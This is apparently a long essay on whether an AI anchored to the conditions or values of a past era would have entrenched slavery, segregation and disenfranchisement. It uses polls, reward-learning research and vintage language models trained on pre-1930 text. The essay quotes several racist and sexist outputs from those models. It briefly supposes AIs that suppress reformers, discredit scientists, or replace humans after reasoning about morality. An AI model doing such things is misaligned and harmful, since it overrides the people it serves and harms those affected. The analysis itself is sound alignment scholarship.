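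Two years later, shortly before the March on Washington, Gallup found that 23% of the people it polled viewed the planned rally favorably and 60% unfavorably, though the unfavorable group included 18% who simply thought the march would accomplish nothing.

These figures overstate the opposition somewhat. Gallup asked the first question only of the 67% of respondents who gave an answer when asked who the Freedom Riders were, and the second only of the 71% who had heard of the march. Among all respondents, about 41% disapproved of the Freedom Riders and about 43% had an unfavorable view of the march. A machine that stopped protests only when a majority opposed them would have stopped both if it counted only people who knew about them, but neither if it counted all adults.

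The opposition was clearer by October 1964, when Gallup asked a full national sample whether Black Americans should stop demonstrating now that they had "made their point", or had to keep demonstrating to get better jobs, housing and schooling. 73% chose the first option, though its wording was rather leading. An AI that acted on this answer would have stopped the voting rights marches in Selma, Alabama, in March 1965. After state troopers attacked the marchers there, a Harris poll found that 48% of Americans sided with the civil rights groups and 21% with the state. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act that August.

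People can dislike a protest without wanting it suppressed, so a defender of the majority rule could tell the machine to consult opinion about laws and leave protests alone. That would have protected the Freedom Riders, but it would not always have produced a clear answer about laws. Pew Research Center's *50 years ago* (2015) reports that in February 1965, 42% of Americans thought the federal government was moving too fast in guaranteeing the rights in the Civil Rights Act and 25% thought it was not moving fast enough, so neither group was a majority.

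The answer also depends on whose opinions the AI draws on. In February 1965, 94% of Black respondents rated Martin Luther King's work for Black Americans' rights positively, while in December 1966, half of white respondents said he was hurting the cause.

#### Interracial marriage

The majority rule would have delayed legal interracial marriage longer than school integration. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) puts approval in 1958 at 4%, but Gallup's *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (2007) appears to list that figure for white respondents only. The 1958 question was about marriage between "white and colored people". Approval among all Americans was 36% in 1978 and did not pass 50% until the 1990s.

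But people can disapprove of a marriage without wanting to make it a crime. Gallup's *Americans Slow to Back Interracial Marriage* (2017) reports a January 1965 poll in which 48% approved of laws that made marriage between Black and white people a crime and 46% disapproved. Nineteen states had such laws at the time, and the Supreme Court struck down all laws of this kind in *Loving v. Virginia* in 1967. Neither side had a majority in the poll, so an AI that required majority support for any change would have kept the laws in 1965, while one that required majority support for any restriction on marriage would have ended them.

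#### Opinions that changed with conditions

A machine that follows public opinion would work better if the conditions it controls did not shape that opinion. *To Secure These Rights* describes an accidental test in 1945, when the US Army ran short of infantry in Europe and put platoons of Black volunteers into eleven white divisions. Researchers later interviewed white soldiers in seven of the divisions. Two thirds said they had opposed the idea at first, and three quarters said their feelings had changed after serving with the Black platoons. White soldiers who had been closer to the experiment were also more willing to accept such platoons in future.

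These were volunteers in wartime, and the white soldiers were describing their earlier opinions from memory, so the size of the change is uncertain. But a machine that kept conditions fixed until opinion shifted could have prevented the shift. If it had stopped the army from mixing the divisions because most of the soldiers objected, the soldiers would not have had the experience that changed their minds. Smith and Sheatsley's figures fit this account. White support for integrated schools, neighborhoods and public transportation rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points a year from 1942 to 1956, and 2.1 points a year from 1956 to 1963, when the boycotts and sit-ins took place. The timing does not prove that the protests caused the faster rise, but a machine that suppressed them would have risked slowing it.

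### Black voters after Reconstruction

An earlier anchor would have prevented one of the largest losses of voting rights in American history. During Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when the federal government enforced the rights of formerly enslaved people in the South, Black men there voted in large numbers. From 1890, southern states wrote new constitutions and laws to stop them.

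Louisiana did so in 1898, and the delegates who wrote the constitution put it into effect without a popular vote. *James Lee Dickey*, a study of a Black leader in Texas, puts the number of Black voters registered in Louisiana at 130,334 in 1896 and 5,320 in 1900, a fall of 96%. The number was lowest in 1922, at 598, according to 64 Parishes, an encyclopedia of Louisiana.

The Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race, so Louisiana's delegates used tests that did not mention race. Voters had to be able to read and write or own enough property. The grandfather clause excused any man who had been entitled to vote on January 1, 1867, along with his sons and grandsons. That date came just before Congress required southern states to let Black men vote. In effect, the delegates set their own anchor date, choosing one that would restore the electorate they wanted.

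An AI anchored to 1896 would have resisted the new constitution if it measured how many Black men were registered to vote, but it would have found no change if it searched the state's laws for explicit racial restrictions on voting. A search of the laws would also have missed much of the suppression that happened outside them. *A Poll Tax by Any Other Name* finds that formal restrictions and informal suppression both reduced Black political participation after Reconstruction, and that each strengthened the other. History Matters estimates that the restrictions cut Black voting rates across the South by almost two thirds.

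By 1950 part of the loss had been reversed. In 1944 the Supreme Court had ruled against the white primary, which excluded Black voters from Democratic primaries, the only southern elections that mattered. But seven states still charged a poll tax in 1947. According to an estimate read out in Congress that July, 10% of potential voters in those states voted in the 1944 presidential election, compared with 49% elsewhere. An AI anchored on 1950 would have resisted a return to the white primary but also defended the remaining poll taxes.

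No anchor date between 1800 and 1965 would have protected all of Louisiana's voters. In 1896 the state had 130,334 registered Black men, but women could not vote in its general elections. In 1950 women had the legal right to vote, but registrars and tests still kept most Black Louisianans of both sexes from voting. Builders could have taken the rules on race from 1896 and the rules on sex from 1950, but only if they already knew which exclusions were wrong. In New Zealand they could have used 1896 alone, because Māori men and women both had the vote by then.

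## AI systems that learn their values from a past era

Builders in 1800 or 1950 could have let their AI learn what people valued, either from how people had arranged the world or from what they had written, instead of picking a law, a voters' roll or an opinion poll for it to follow. Researchers have tried the first method with small simulated robots and the second with language models trained on old books and newspapers.

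### Learning from the state of the world

Suppose a robot enters a room where someone has lived for years and finds a vase standing in the middle of the floor. Anyone who didn't care about the vase would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot can infer that the resident wants it intact. Shah and colleagues, who also ran the toy train experiments, turned this inference into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

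The algorithm describes each state s by a list of features, f(s), such as the number of broken vases. It assumes that the resident, Alice, receives a reward of θ·f(s) in each state, where θ is a list of unknown weights, one for each feature. It also assumes that Alice usually chooses actions that bring her more reward but sometimes makes mistakes. For any θ, the robot can then work out how likely each possible history of the room is, and add up the histories that end in the room as it is now:

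p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

Here s₀ is the state in which the robot finds the room, and the sum covers every history τ that ends in s₀. The robot looks for the θ that maximizes this probability, because those wishes best explain the room. It adds them to the reward for its own task, and the designers choose how much the task counts.

In one test, the room had three apple trees and a basket. The basket was empty when Alice started and held two apples when the new robot arrived. Nobody gave the robot a task, but it inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and picked more. Robots penalized for causing change picked none. The new robot also did better with the battery-powered train, which both penalized robots had let stop. It saw that one battery was gone and the train was still running, inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and delivered the remaining battery.

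These results improve on a penalty on change, which gives a machine no reason to help anyone. But a machine that made the same inference in Jamaica in 1800, after seeing ships land captives, would have concluded that people wanted more captives landed, much as the robot concluded that Alice wanted more apples picked. It would then have had a reason to join the slave trade. A machine with a fixed baseline might have kept the trade at its existing size, but it would have had no reason to expand it.

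The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from Alice's route but directly on the robot's. Alice would not have gone near this vase even if she didn't mind breaking it, so its survival was no evidence of her wishes. The robot gave broken vases a weight close to zero and walked through the vase. When the researchers told the robot less about where Alice had started, it considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase.

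The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too long, it still learns what not to break, but it underestimates how much she cared about her goal. If she picked only two apples in 100 steps, for example, the robot infers that she doesn't care much about apples. By the same reasoning, a machine that looked back over nearly two centuries of American slavery and found a few recent emancipation laws in the North would have concluded that people cared very little about abolition.

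Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred reward "will usually prefer the status quo". They suggest that a robot could ask Alice when her inferred wishes conflict with its task. They also suggest treating the room as the work of several people with different goals, which matters a great deal for an AI anchored on the world of 1800, but they leave this to future research.

### Planters and the people they enslaved

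Alice lives alone. Suppose instead that planters and the people they enslave live on one estate, and that each year the planters decide whether slavery continues. Let θ be the reward from another year of slavery compared with a year of freedom. If the machine treats the whole estate as one Alice, the probability that she keeps slavery in a given year is

p = e^θ / (1 + e^θ)

This probability is 88% if θ is 2, 50% if θ is 0 and 12% if θ is -2. Since slavery is still in place, positive values of θ fit the evidence better. The probability keeps rising as θ grows, so the machine also needs a prior, an initial assumption that θ is probably close to zero. With a bell-shaped prior centered on zero and a standard deviation of 1, its best estimate of θ is about 0.4 after one year of slavery and about 2.8 after fifty.

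Now let the machine estimate a separate weight for each group, θ_P for the planters and θ_E for the people they enslave. Slavery continues whenever the planters choose it, so its probability in a given year is

p = e^θ_P / (1 + e^θ_P)

θ_E does not appear in this formula. Slavery is exactly as likely to continue if the enslaved people hate it as if they like it, so the machine learns nothing about their wishes, and its estimate of θ_E stays at zero. The robot gave the distant vase a weight near zero for a similar reason, which was that Alice could not have affected it.

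Counting everyone equally doesn't solve the problem. On an estate with one owner and nine enslaved people, the total after fifty years is 2.8 + 9 × 0 = 2.8, so the machine concludes that slavery benefits the estate as a whole. An estimate of θ_E slightly below -0.3 would reverse that conclusion, but the machine has no evidence that would produce one.

In a follow-up paper, *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the method from small boards to simulated robot bodies. They write that an agent must distinguish what a user deliberately designed from what the user couldn't control. In their example, Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, which makes it hard to infer how clean he would like it to be. The difficulty is greater for an estate worked by enslaved people, who had far less control over it than Bob has over his room.

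Actions taken under threat are hard to interpret, so the machine would also have difficulty learning what enslaved people valued from what they did. Suppose that an attempt to escape succeeds one time in fifty, that freedom is worth 10 points to an enslaved man, and that the punishment for a failed attempt takes away 1 point. An attempt is then worth -0.78 points to him on average (0.02 × 10 - 0.98 × 1), and under the same model of choice he tries in 31% of years. A man who placed no value on freedom would try almost as often, in 27% of years, because the model allows for mistakes. A machine that ignored the odds and the punishment would conclude that even the man who values freedom slightly preferred to stay, since he stayed more often than he ran.

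The slaveholders' precautions are better evidence of what enslaved people wanted. Southern states sent out patrols to stop enslaved people on the roads, and in 1793 Congress passed a law to help owners recover people who had fled to another state. A machine that modeled both groups could have inferred from the patrols alone that enslaved people wanted to leave, because owners would not have needed patrols to hold people who wanted to stay.

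The algorithm can make that inference only if its builders model enslaved people as people with wishes. It divides the world into Alice, whose wishes explain the world's state, and surroundings that follow fixed rules, such as apple trees and toy trains. In 1800 the law treated enslaved people as property, so a builder could easily have put them among the surroundings.

### Dissent in 1800

An AI that searched for disagreement about slavery in 1800 would have found a great deal. In Saint-Domingue, where revolt had already ended slavery for nearly half a million people, Toussaint Louverture, a former slave, was taking control of the whole colony. In Virginia that August, an enslaved blacksmith named Gabriel planned to seize Richmond with a force of enslaved men and take Governor James Monroe hostage. A storm delayed the revolt, and two enslaved men told their owner about the plan. Virginia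 hanged Gabriel and about 25 others.

Escape was more common than revolt. During the American war of independence, thousands of enslaved people fled to the British army, and in 1783 British ships carried about 3,000 Black people out of New York. Newspapers regularly printed owners' advertisements for runaways.

Other opponents of slavery sent petitions. In 1777 a group of Black men in Massachusetts, including the abolitionist Prince Hall, asked the legislature to free the state's slaves, pointing out that Americans were fighting Britain for the same right. In January 1800 Congress received a petition from Absalom Jones and other free Black Philadelphians, who asked it to act against the slave trade and the kidnapping of free people and to prepare for emancipation. The House voted 85 to 1 to give no encouragement to the parts of the petition that went beyond its constitutional powers.

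About one in six Americans was enslaved in 1800, and none of them could vote for a member of the House, so that vote makes opinion look closer to unanimous than it was. An AI's builders could have treated slavery as settled in 1800 only by leaving out the views of the people it affected most.

A defender of anchoring can also use this evidence, because the original argument recommends staying with conditions people agree on, and people disagreed about slavery. An AI that avoided contested conditions, rather than unfamiliar ones, would have had a reason to move away from slavery. But planters contested emancipation too, so the AI could not have used that rule to choose between the two.

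Much of the written evidence of this dissent comes from the people who punished it. Historians know Gabriel's plan largely from trial testimony, and owners wrote the advertisements for runaways. An AI that learned its values by reading would have learned about enslaved people's wishes mostly from the words of slaveholders and officials.

### Language models trained on old text

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text, so it picks up the text's opinions as well as its grammar. A vintage language model learns only from text written before a chosen date. Researchers train such models from scratch because it is hard to remove what a modern model has already learned. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave a modern model samples of period prose to imitate, but its output did not match the period's style. Further training on old text produced imitations that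 fooled an automated judge but not human readers.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Latest date of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several versions, from 1913 to 1946 |

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model they trained on English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They used nothing published after 1930 because later works were still under copyright in the United States. For comparison, they also trained a "modern twin" of the same design on text from the web.

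Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913, 97.68% of it from Harvard Library's digitized books (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B as a family of models with different cutoff dates, so it is the closest of the three to an AI with an adjustable anchor date.

A newly trained model can only continue text, so its builders usually tune it to answer questions. Modern values can enter at this stage, because the examples or ratings used for tuning normally come from living people or other AI models. When tuning talkie, Levine and colleagues avoided modern chat transcripts and, according to Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, used etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides instead. Luo and colleagues warn that the tuning may still have brought in modern habits, because it used feedback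 from a modern AI.

TypewriterLM's tuning data followed a stricter rule, under which every answer could contain only words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A modern model, Claude Opus, wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and people checked them.

### Testing the cutoff

Researchers mainly use two tests to check whether a model lacks later knowledge. The first measures surprise, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the words in a description of an event. Levine and colleagues tested nearly 5,000 event descriptions from The New York Times and found that talkie's surprise increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Before tuning, talkie averaged 1.14 bits of surprise per byte of text for events before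 its cutoff and 1.61 for events after it. A modern model's surprise stayed roughly flat across the decades.

The second test consists of direct questions to the model about events. A strict pass requires the right year and at least one correct fact that was not in the question. TypewriterLM passed on 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of later ones, while talkie passed on 34.5% of earlier events and none of the later ones. TypewriterLM's low score on later events isn't very reassuring, because its score on earlier events was also low.

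Text from after the cutoff date has leaked into both models' training data. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. An early version of TypewriterLM correctly explained that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 abolished segregation. Luo and colleagues traced this leak to a volume of the journal of the House of Representatives, whose library record gave the year the series began, 1789, instead of the year of the volume.

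Later facts are easier to detect in a model's training data than later values. A mention of Roosevelt shows that the data included later text, but a tolerant remark about race could come from later text or from a tolerant writer of 1905. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that social values from after 1913 may have entered TypewriterLM without their tests detecting them.

Any model that learns from everything written before a date will also absorb opinions from long before it. The historian Benjamin Breen, who writes Res Obscura, asked 100 copies of talkie what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. One copy named James Buchanan as president and Abraham Lincoln as his likely successor. The etiquette manuals, some of them Victorian, probably account for part of the reason the dates were so early. If people in 1930 had trained a machine on all the writing they had, it could have ended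 up with the values of a time when nearly four million Americans were enslaved.

### What the models answer about race and women

Polay, Farr and Jack, in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, asked the language model talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. The answer was no, and included the statement that "Black and white should be kept separate". The paper also quotes an answer describing women as intellectually inferior to men. These are single answers to pointed questions, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

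Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic measurement in *Time Machine Experiments*. They took eight questions from old Gallup polls and four from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and rewrote them as sentences for a model to finish. One was about a wife who works although her husband earns enough for them both. The others covered topics including contraception, the death penalty, interracial marriage, homosexuality and women in high political office. The researchers sampled 25 completions of each sentence from each model.

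Talkie and the modern model GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve subjects. The answer that the researchers chose to represent talkie called interracial marriage "unsuccessful" because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Talkie called the death penalty for murder justifiable. Its answers on euthanasia and on hitting children were sometimes in favor and sometimes against.

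Ten out of twelve probably overstates how much the two models differ. Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested subjects and took their General Social Survey questions from those on which opinion had changed most. GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of 300 initial answers, so the researchers made it choose. The paper also describes talkie as untuned in one place and tuned in another, so it is unclear how much the tuning affected the verdicts.

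The match with real opinion was weak. On five of the eight Gallup questions, talkie's usual verdict agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll. Tossing a coin would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls also came after talkie's cutoff, some by decades, so opinion may have changed in between. The measurement is good evidence that old text produces values very different from those of a current model, but it doesn't do much to show that they are the values of the public in 1930.

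The researchers then had 240 people each talk with one of the two models and predict its verdicts. Several of those who talked with talkie noticed that it endorsed equality in general but not for particular groups. Participants also rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good, both before and after the conversation. The talkie group's average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7, while the GPT-5.5 group's fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

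The pattern also appears in Polish. Kocur (2026) trained much smaller models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, mostly from periodicals, and warns in *Wieszcz-XIX* that they reproduce the period's prejudices, including antisemitic statements.

Slavery was not one of the twelve subjects. A model from 1930 would be a poor guide to what people thought about slavery in 1800 anyway, because by 1930 it had been illegal in the United States for 65 years and in most British colonies for almost a century. A model with a cutoff of 1800 would be better, but there is much less text to train it on. Most of TypewriterLM's collection, which goes back to 1700, dates from the nineteenth century.

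### Whose writing survives

Polay and Jack, doctoral students in history, and Farr, a doctoral student in computer science, mainly object that talkie presents the opinions of a narrow group as the voice of 1930. They argue that white, male and wealthy writers probably dominate its training text, because those writers were the ones who got published and whose work libraries kept and later scanned. Handwritten sources are missing, as are most sources in other languages. Historians have spent decades recovering the experience of enslaved and Indigenous people from ledgers, oral traditions and the margins of official documents, but almost none of that material is in a form a model can read.

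Breen's tests support this criticism. When he asked 70 copies of talkie about themselves, they overwhelmingly described themselves as men, often living in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. TypewriterLM's training text is also lopsided. Records of trials at London's Old Bailey, which preserve the speech of many ordinary people, make up 0.07% of it.

Farr had raised the problem with two of talkie's developers five months before its release, when they met to discuss historical archives. She says they showed only vague interest. Polay and colleagues also criticize the decision to release the model without the usual training against offensive answers. The developers later added a filter that hides some answers until the user asks to see them.

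The developers give practical reasons for their choices. Duvenaud said on a podcast that they wanted everything to be publicly available, and that 1930 was the latest date with almost no legal difficulties. They used only English texts because they could check those sources themselves, and they call adding other languages a high priority, partly to represent more perspectives. Polay and colleagues report that the team described training the model out of its offensive opinions as putting a thumb on the scale. Their critics reply that the choice of texts had already biased the model.

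The critics are right that talkie should not be mistaken for the public of 1930. But a model trained on whatever text was easy to collect is the more realistic case for the thought experiment. Builders in 1930 would have had much the same libraries and little reason to correct for their bias. A machine they built to learn what people valued would have learned mostly from the people who published, just as the machine on the estate learned only from the people who controlled the outcome.

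### Reformers in the old text

The two sources of values differ in whose views they reflect. Enslaved people had almost no influence on who owned the estate, but some of slavery's opponents got into print. English writing from before 1913 includes the speeches of William Wilberforce, the autobiographies of Frederick Douglass and other people who had escaped from slavery, and a century of arguments for women's rights. Parliamentary debates make up only 0.36% of TypewriterLM's training text. Khursheed and colleagues counted late nineteenth-century speeches on women's political rights and found that more than half were in favor, at a time when no woman could vote for Parliament. A machine that learned from those speeches would have been closer to accepting women's suffrage than one that learned from the electoral roll.

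Old text doesn't contain a single set of values. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) remark in *Chronologic* that people in 1876 differed from one another as much as people do in 2026. They tested models with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, including the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and English books published in Bombay and Tokyo. Many questions specify whose view the model should give, such as one on how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A British government commission in 1882 credited Macaulay, whereas an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 credited Indians.

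On the questions that required writing a passage from a particular point of view, talkie scored 32.9 out of 100 and the modern model GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4, on a scale set so that authentic passages average 90. The modern model is much larger, so the gap doesn't show that later knowledge helps, but it does show that training only on old text is not enough to make a model good at telling one old point of view from another. Without instructions about whose view to take, a model tends to give the view its training made most likely, which depends on how often each opinion appeared in print and how its builders tuned it.

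### From opinions to goals

A model can express the opinions of 1930 without being an optimizer that preserves the world as it was then. On its own, talkie produces text in response to questions, and it has no baseline and no penalty for change. It could express disapproval of interracial marriage in every answer without preventing any such marriage.

Developers could connect the two by using a vintage model to judge another AI's actions, much as they already use language models to rate other models' answers. Like the machine with a planter's moral code, the resulting machine would have fixed values but no anchor on conditions. It would prevent interracial marriages if it could do so with little effort, because the judge would give them low scores. Goodhart's law would apply too, because the machine could find outcomes so unlike anything in the old books that the judge's ratings would be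 meaningless.

A penalty for departures from 1930 would limit that danger, but the penalty and the judge would often count against the same reforms. A machine with a fixed baseline would already resist integrated schools because they were a change, and a judge that rated segregation higher would give it a second reason. With an inaction baseline, the penalty would work against the judge's prejudice, as it did against the plantation machine's incentive to keep slavery.

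A judge trained on old text might also respond to argument. People who talked with talkie found it inconsistent about equality, and the Massachusetts petitioners of 1777 had found the same inconsistency in their legislature. If a machine trained on the writings of that time had tried to make its values consistent, it could have extended the principle of equality to enslaved people, or it could have dropped the principle and kept slavery, as some southern defenders of slavery did in the 19th century when they rejected the claim that all men are created equal.

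## What the past cases show about anchoring on the present

Nobody plans to anchor an AI on 1800 or 1950. The historical cases matter because people might anchor one on the present, and critics use the past to predict what it would do. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An AI anchored on 1800 or 1950 would have preserved grave wrongs.
2. Most people with power at the time did not see them as grave wrongs.
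3. We are in a similar position today.
4. So an AI anchored on the present would probably preserve grave wrongs too.

Premise 1 is true of machines with a fixed baseline, but a machine with an inaction baseline would mostly not have interfered with reformers. The argument is therefore a much weaker reason to reject the inaction design.

Premise 2 explains why the builders would not have corrected the problem themselves. If they had seen slavery as a grave wrong, they could have left it out of the deviation measure or rewarded the machine for ending it. Taken literally, the premise overstates how blind people were, since many eighteenth-century Britons thought slavery was wrong and did nothing about it. But builders who mildly disapproved of slavery would probably have left it in the baseline too. The weaker claim that most powerful people did not think slavery was wrong enough to act against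 is enough for the argument.

Premise 3, which the philosopher Evan Williams has defended, depends on evidence about the present. Even if it is true, the conclusion is narrower than critics sometimes suppose. The conclusion is that an anchored AI would preserve grave wrongs, which doesn't settle whether people would be better off without one.

### Disasters and gains since 1800 and 1950

Critics of anchoring cite changes that almost everyone now approves of. Citing the worst changes of the same period could make anchoring look wise.

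World War I killed roughly 20 million people. World War II killed 70 to 85 million, about 3% of everyone alive in 1940. The Nazi regime and its allies murdered six million Jews, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Ideally, an AI anchored on the world of 1800 would have prevented both wars and the Holocaust, as well as losses of voting rights like Louisiana's.

An AI anchored on the world of 1950 would ideally have prevented China's Great Leap Forward. From 1958 the government forced farmers into communes and set ambitious grain targets. Local officials reported far more grain than farmers had harvested, the state took its share based on those reports, and at least 15 million people died in the famine that followed. Anchoring is meant to prevent failures like this, where people with great power pursue a bad proxy in conditions nobody has tried before.

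The growth of nuclear arsenals also belongs on the list. In 1950 the world had a few hundred warheads, nearly all of them American. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986.

In practice, an AI anchored on the past would not have cleanly separated these disasters from other changes. Most German states denied Jews full civil rights in 1800, so an AI anchored on that year might have resisted both the Holocaust and the laws that made German Jews equal citizens. One anchored on 1986, when the world had 70,300 nuclear warheads, would have resisted the disarmament of the 1990s.

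#### What the same anchors would have cost

The gains since 1800 are also large departures from conditions in that year. Most of the figures in the table come from *The short history of global living conditions and why it matters* (2016, since updated), published by Our World in Data, a website of long-run statistics. The 1950 child mortality figure is from the same site's *child mortality*, and the latest warhead count is from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

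| Feature of the world | 1800 | 1950 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who die before age five | 43% | 22.5% | 4% (2021) |
| People in extreme poverty | Nearly 80% (1820) | About half | Under 10% (2019) |
| People living in democracies | Almost none | 25% | More than half |
| Nuclear warheads | None | A few hundred | 12,187 (2026) |

Incomes rose too. WID.world's *Global Economic Inequality* puts the average yearly income per person at about €900 in 1800 and nearly €14,000 in 2025, after adjusting for inflation. The poorest half of the world received 14% of all income in 1820 and only 8% in 2025, but because the average grew about sixteenfold, their own incomes still rose roughly ninefold. A machine anchored on 1950 would have had less to prevent, though still a great deal. Average income grew 4.4-fold between 1950 and 2016, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries achieved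 economic growth?*

The fall in child mortality alone outweighs the deaths in the wars. The United Nations report *Levels and trends in child mortality* (UN IGME, 2026) estimates that 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024. About 53 million would have died at the 1800 death rate, and about 28 million at the 1950 rate. The extra deaths would exceed the death toll of World War II in less than two years at the 1800 rate, and in less than four at the 1950 rate.

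These figures assume today's number of births. If the machine had also held the world's population at its 1800 level of 1 billion, far fewer children would have died, but most people now alive would never have been born. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss.

The critics' usual examples leave out the world wars, but also vaccines and sewers. Including all three makes a fixed anchor look worse, at least when we count deaths.

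#### What the count leaves out

A defender can reply that some changes would have been easier for the machine to stop than others. Child mortality fell because millions of people, in many countries, improved food, housing, sanitation and medicine. Small groups of leaders made the decisions behind World War II and the Great Leap Forward. A machine interferes where it is easy to do so, so it might have stopped more of the disasters than of the gains.

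This is plausible, but some of the gains depended on a few people. Before scientists established in the later nineteenth century that germs cause disease, doctors went from post-mortems to deliveries without washing their hands. An AI could have delayed the change to handwashing by discrediting a few scientists. Other discoveries led to both gains and disasters. Fritz Haber's method of making ammonia from air, which he demonstrated in 1909, produces the fertilizer that feeds much of humanity, and it also supplied Germany with explosives during World War I.

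The count also leaves out disasters that nearly happened. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its crew was out of radio contact and did not know whether a world war had begun. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), the captain and the political officer both agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. On any other submarine in the area, their agreement would have been enough. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the whole flotilla, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow.

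If Arkhipov had been on another submarine, the figures since 1950 might look very different. Suppose the Cold War carried a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would have killed two billion people. The expected toll is 200 million, which a count of actual deaths leaves out. That equals about nine years of extra child deaths at the 1950 rate, so the gains since 1950 would still be larger. But if the war could have ended civilization, the loss would include everyone who might have lived afterward, and the comparison could easily favor the anchor.

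A fair count therefore depends on how we weigh risks that people happened to survive. It also depends on the deviation measure, because a machine that tracked only deaths in war would have allowed sewers. No total can refute premise 1, because an anchor that prevented both world wars but kept slavery would still have preserved a grave wrong. The lives it saved would be relevant to whether that tradeoff was acceptable.

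### Judging 1800 by later standards

Premise 1 also depends on slavery having been a grave wrong in 1800. Almost everyone today agrees that it was, but we grew up in societies that abolitionists had already changed. If slavery's defenders had won, people in 2026 might remember abolitionism as a dangerous delusion and be grateful to the AI that stopped it. A long change in values tends to look like progress to the people at the end of it, whatever its direction. How much this weakens the argument depends on what moral progress is.

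#### Progress as discovery

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, slavery was wrong in 1800 even though planters approved of it, and premise 1 is true no matter who asserts it or when. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes but does not endorse a common version of this view, in which people discover moral truths by reflection and reasoning, much as they discover scientific and mathematical ones.

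A realist still has to explain why later people would see the truth better. One answer is that they often had better information. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson collected evidence from sailors about conditions on slave ships, and former slaves published accounts of their lives. People who changed their minds after reading this evidence were at least responding to facts about slavery, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that their new opinion was an improvement.

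Builders who accept moral realism may also be tempted to drop the anchor and let an AI find the moral truth for itself, which Hendrycks and colleagues argue would be safe only if three assumptions held. These are that moral claims are true or false in a way that reason can discover, that the true ones would be good for humans when AIs applied them, and that AIs that knew them would act on them. Human sociopaths can understand morality without acting on it. An AI that maximized the well-being of all life might conclude that AIs need fewer resources than humans to be happy, and replace humans with them. One that tried to help the worst-off might leave humans out of its social contract, as many humans leave out livestock.

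Hendrycks and colleagues think it would be unwise to stake humanity's future on all three assumptions being true. A realist can therefore accept the critics' whole argument about 1800 and still want some restraint on what an AI does today.

#### Error by one's own standards

People can also be wrong by standards they already hold. The Massachusetts petitioners of 1777 argued that their legislature was. Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that follows people's better-informed wishes applies the same idea to everyone.

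On this reading, premise 1 means that the anchor would have preserved something the people of 1800 would have rejected if they had thought it through. This is probably true of many Americans who sincerely believed that all men are created equal. It is less clearly true of planters, who could have made their views consistent by giving up the belief in equality. Many enslaved people already wanted slavery to end, so we don't need to guess what they would have wanted on reflection.

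In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) criticize the assumption behind this approach, which is that people disagree because of bias, missing information or poor reasoning, and would converge if they overcame these. They call this view "mistake theory", a term they borrow from Scott Alexander. When they posted a version of the paper on an internet forum, a reader objected that Yudkowsky's proposal acts only where human values are already coherent and does not impose coherence on anyone. A co-author answered that any practical version of the proposal has to use its builders' own understanding of which values cohere, so to someone from another culture the result would look the same as an imposition.

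People building an AI in 1800 would have had this problem too. They might have sincerely reported that all thoughtful people, given enough time, would agree that property is important.

#### Progress as mending

Leibo and colleagues prefer the view of the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to "sewing together a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt" rather than to getting a clearer view of something true and deep. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, though they write that the opinions are their own.

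Leibo and colleagues compare the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one morality to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Replacing that axiom gives a different geometry that is just as consistent, and they think an account of AI safety can likewise do without the assumption of agreement. They point out that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Diverse societies hold together anyway because of courts, legislatures, habits of compromise and sometimes force.

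If this pragmatist view is right, nobody in the nineteenth century discovered a fact about slavery that the planters had missed. People changed their laws and habits, and we condemn slavery as members of the societies that resulted. A pragmatist can condemn it as firmly as anyone else, but cannot appeal to a standard outside human practice.

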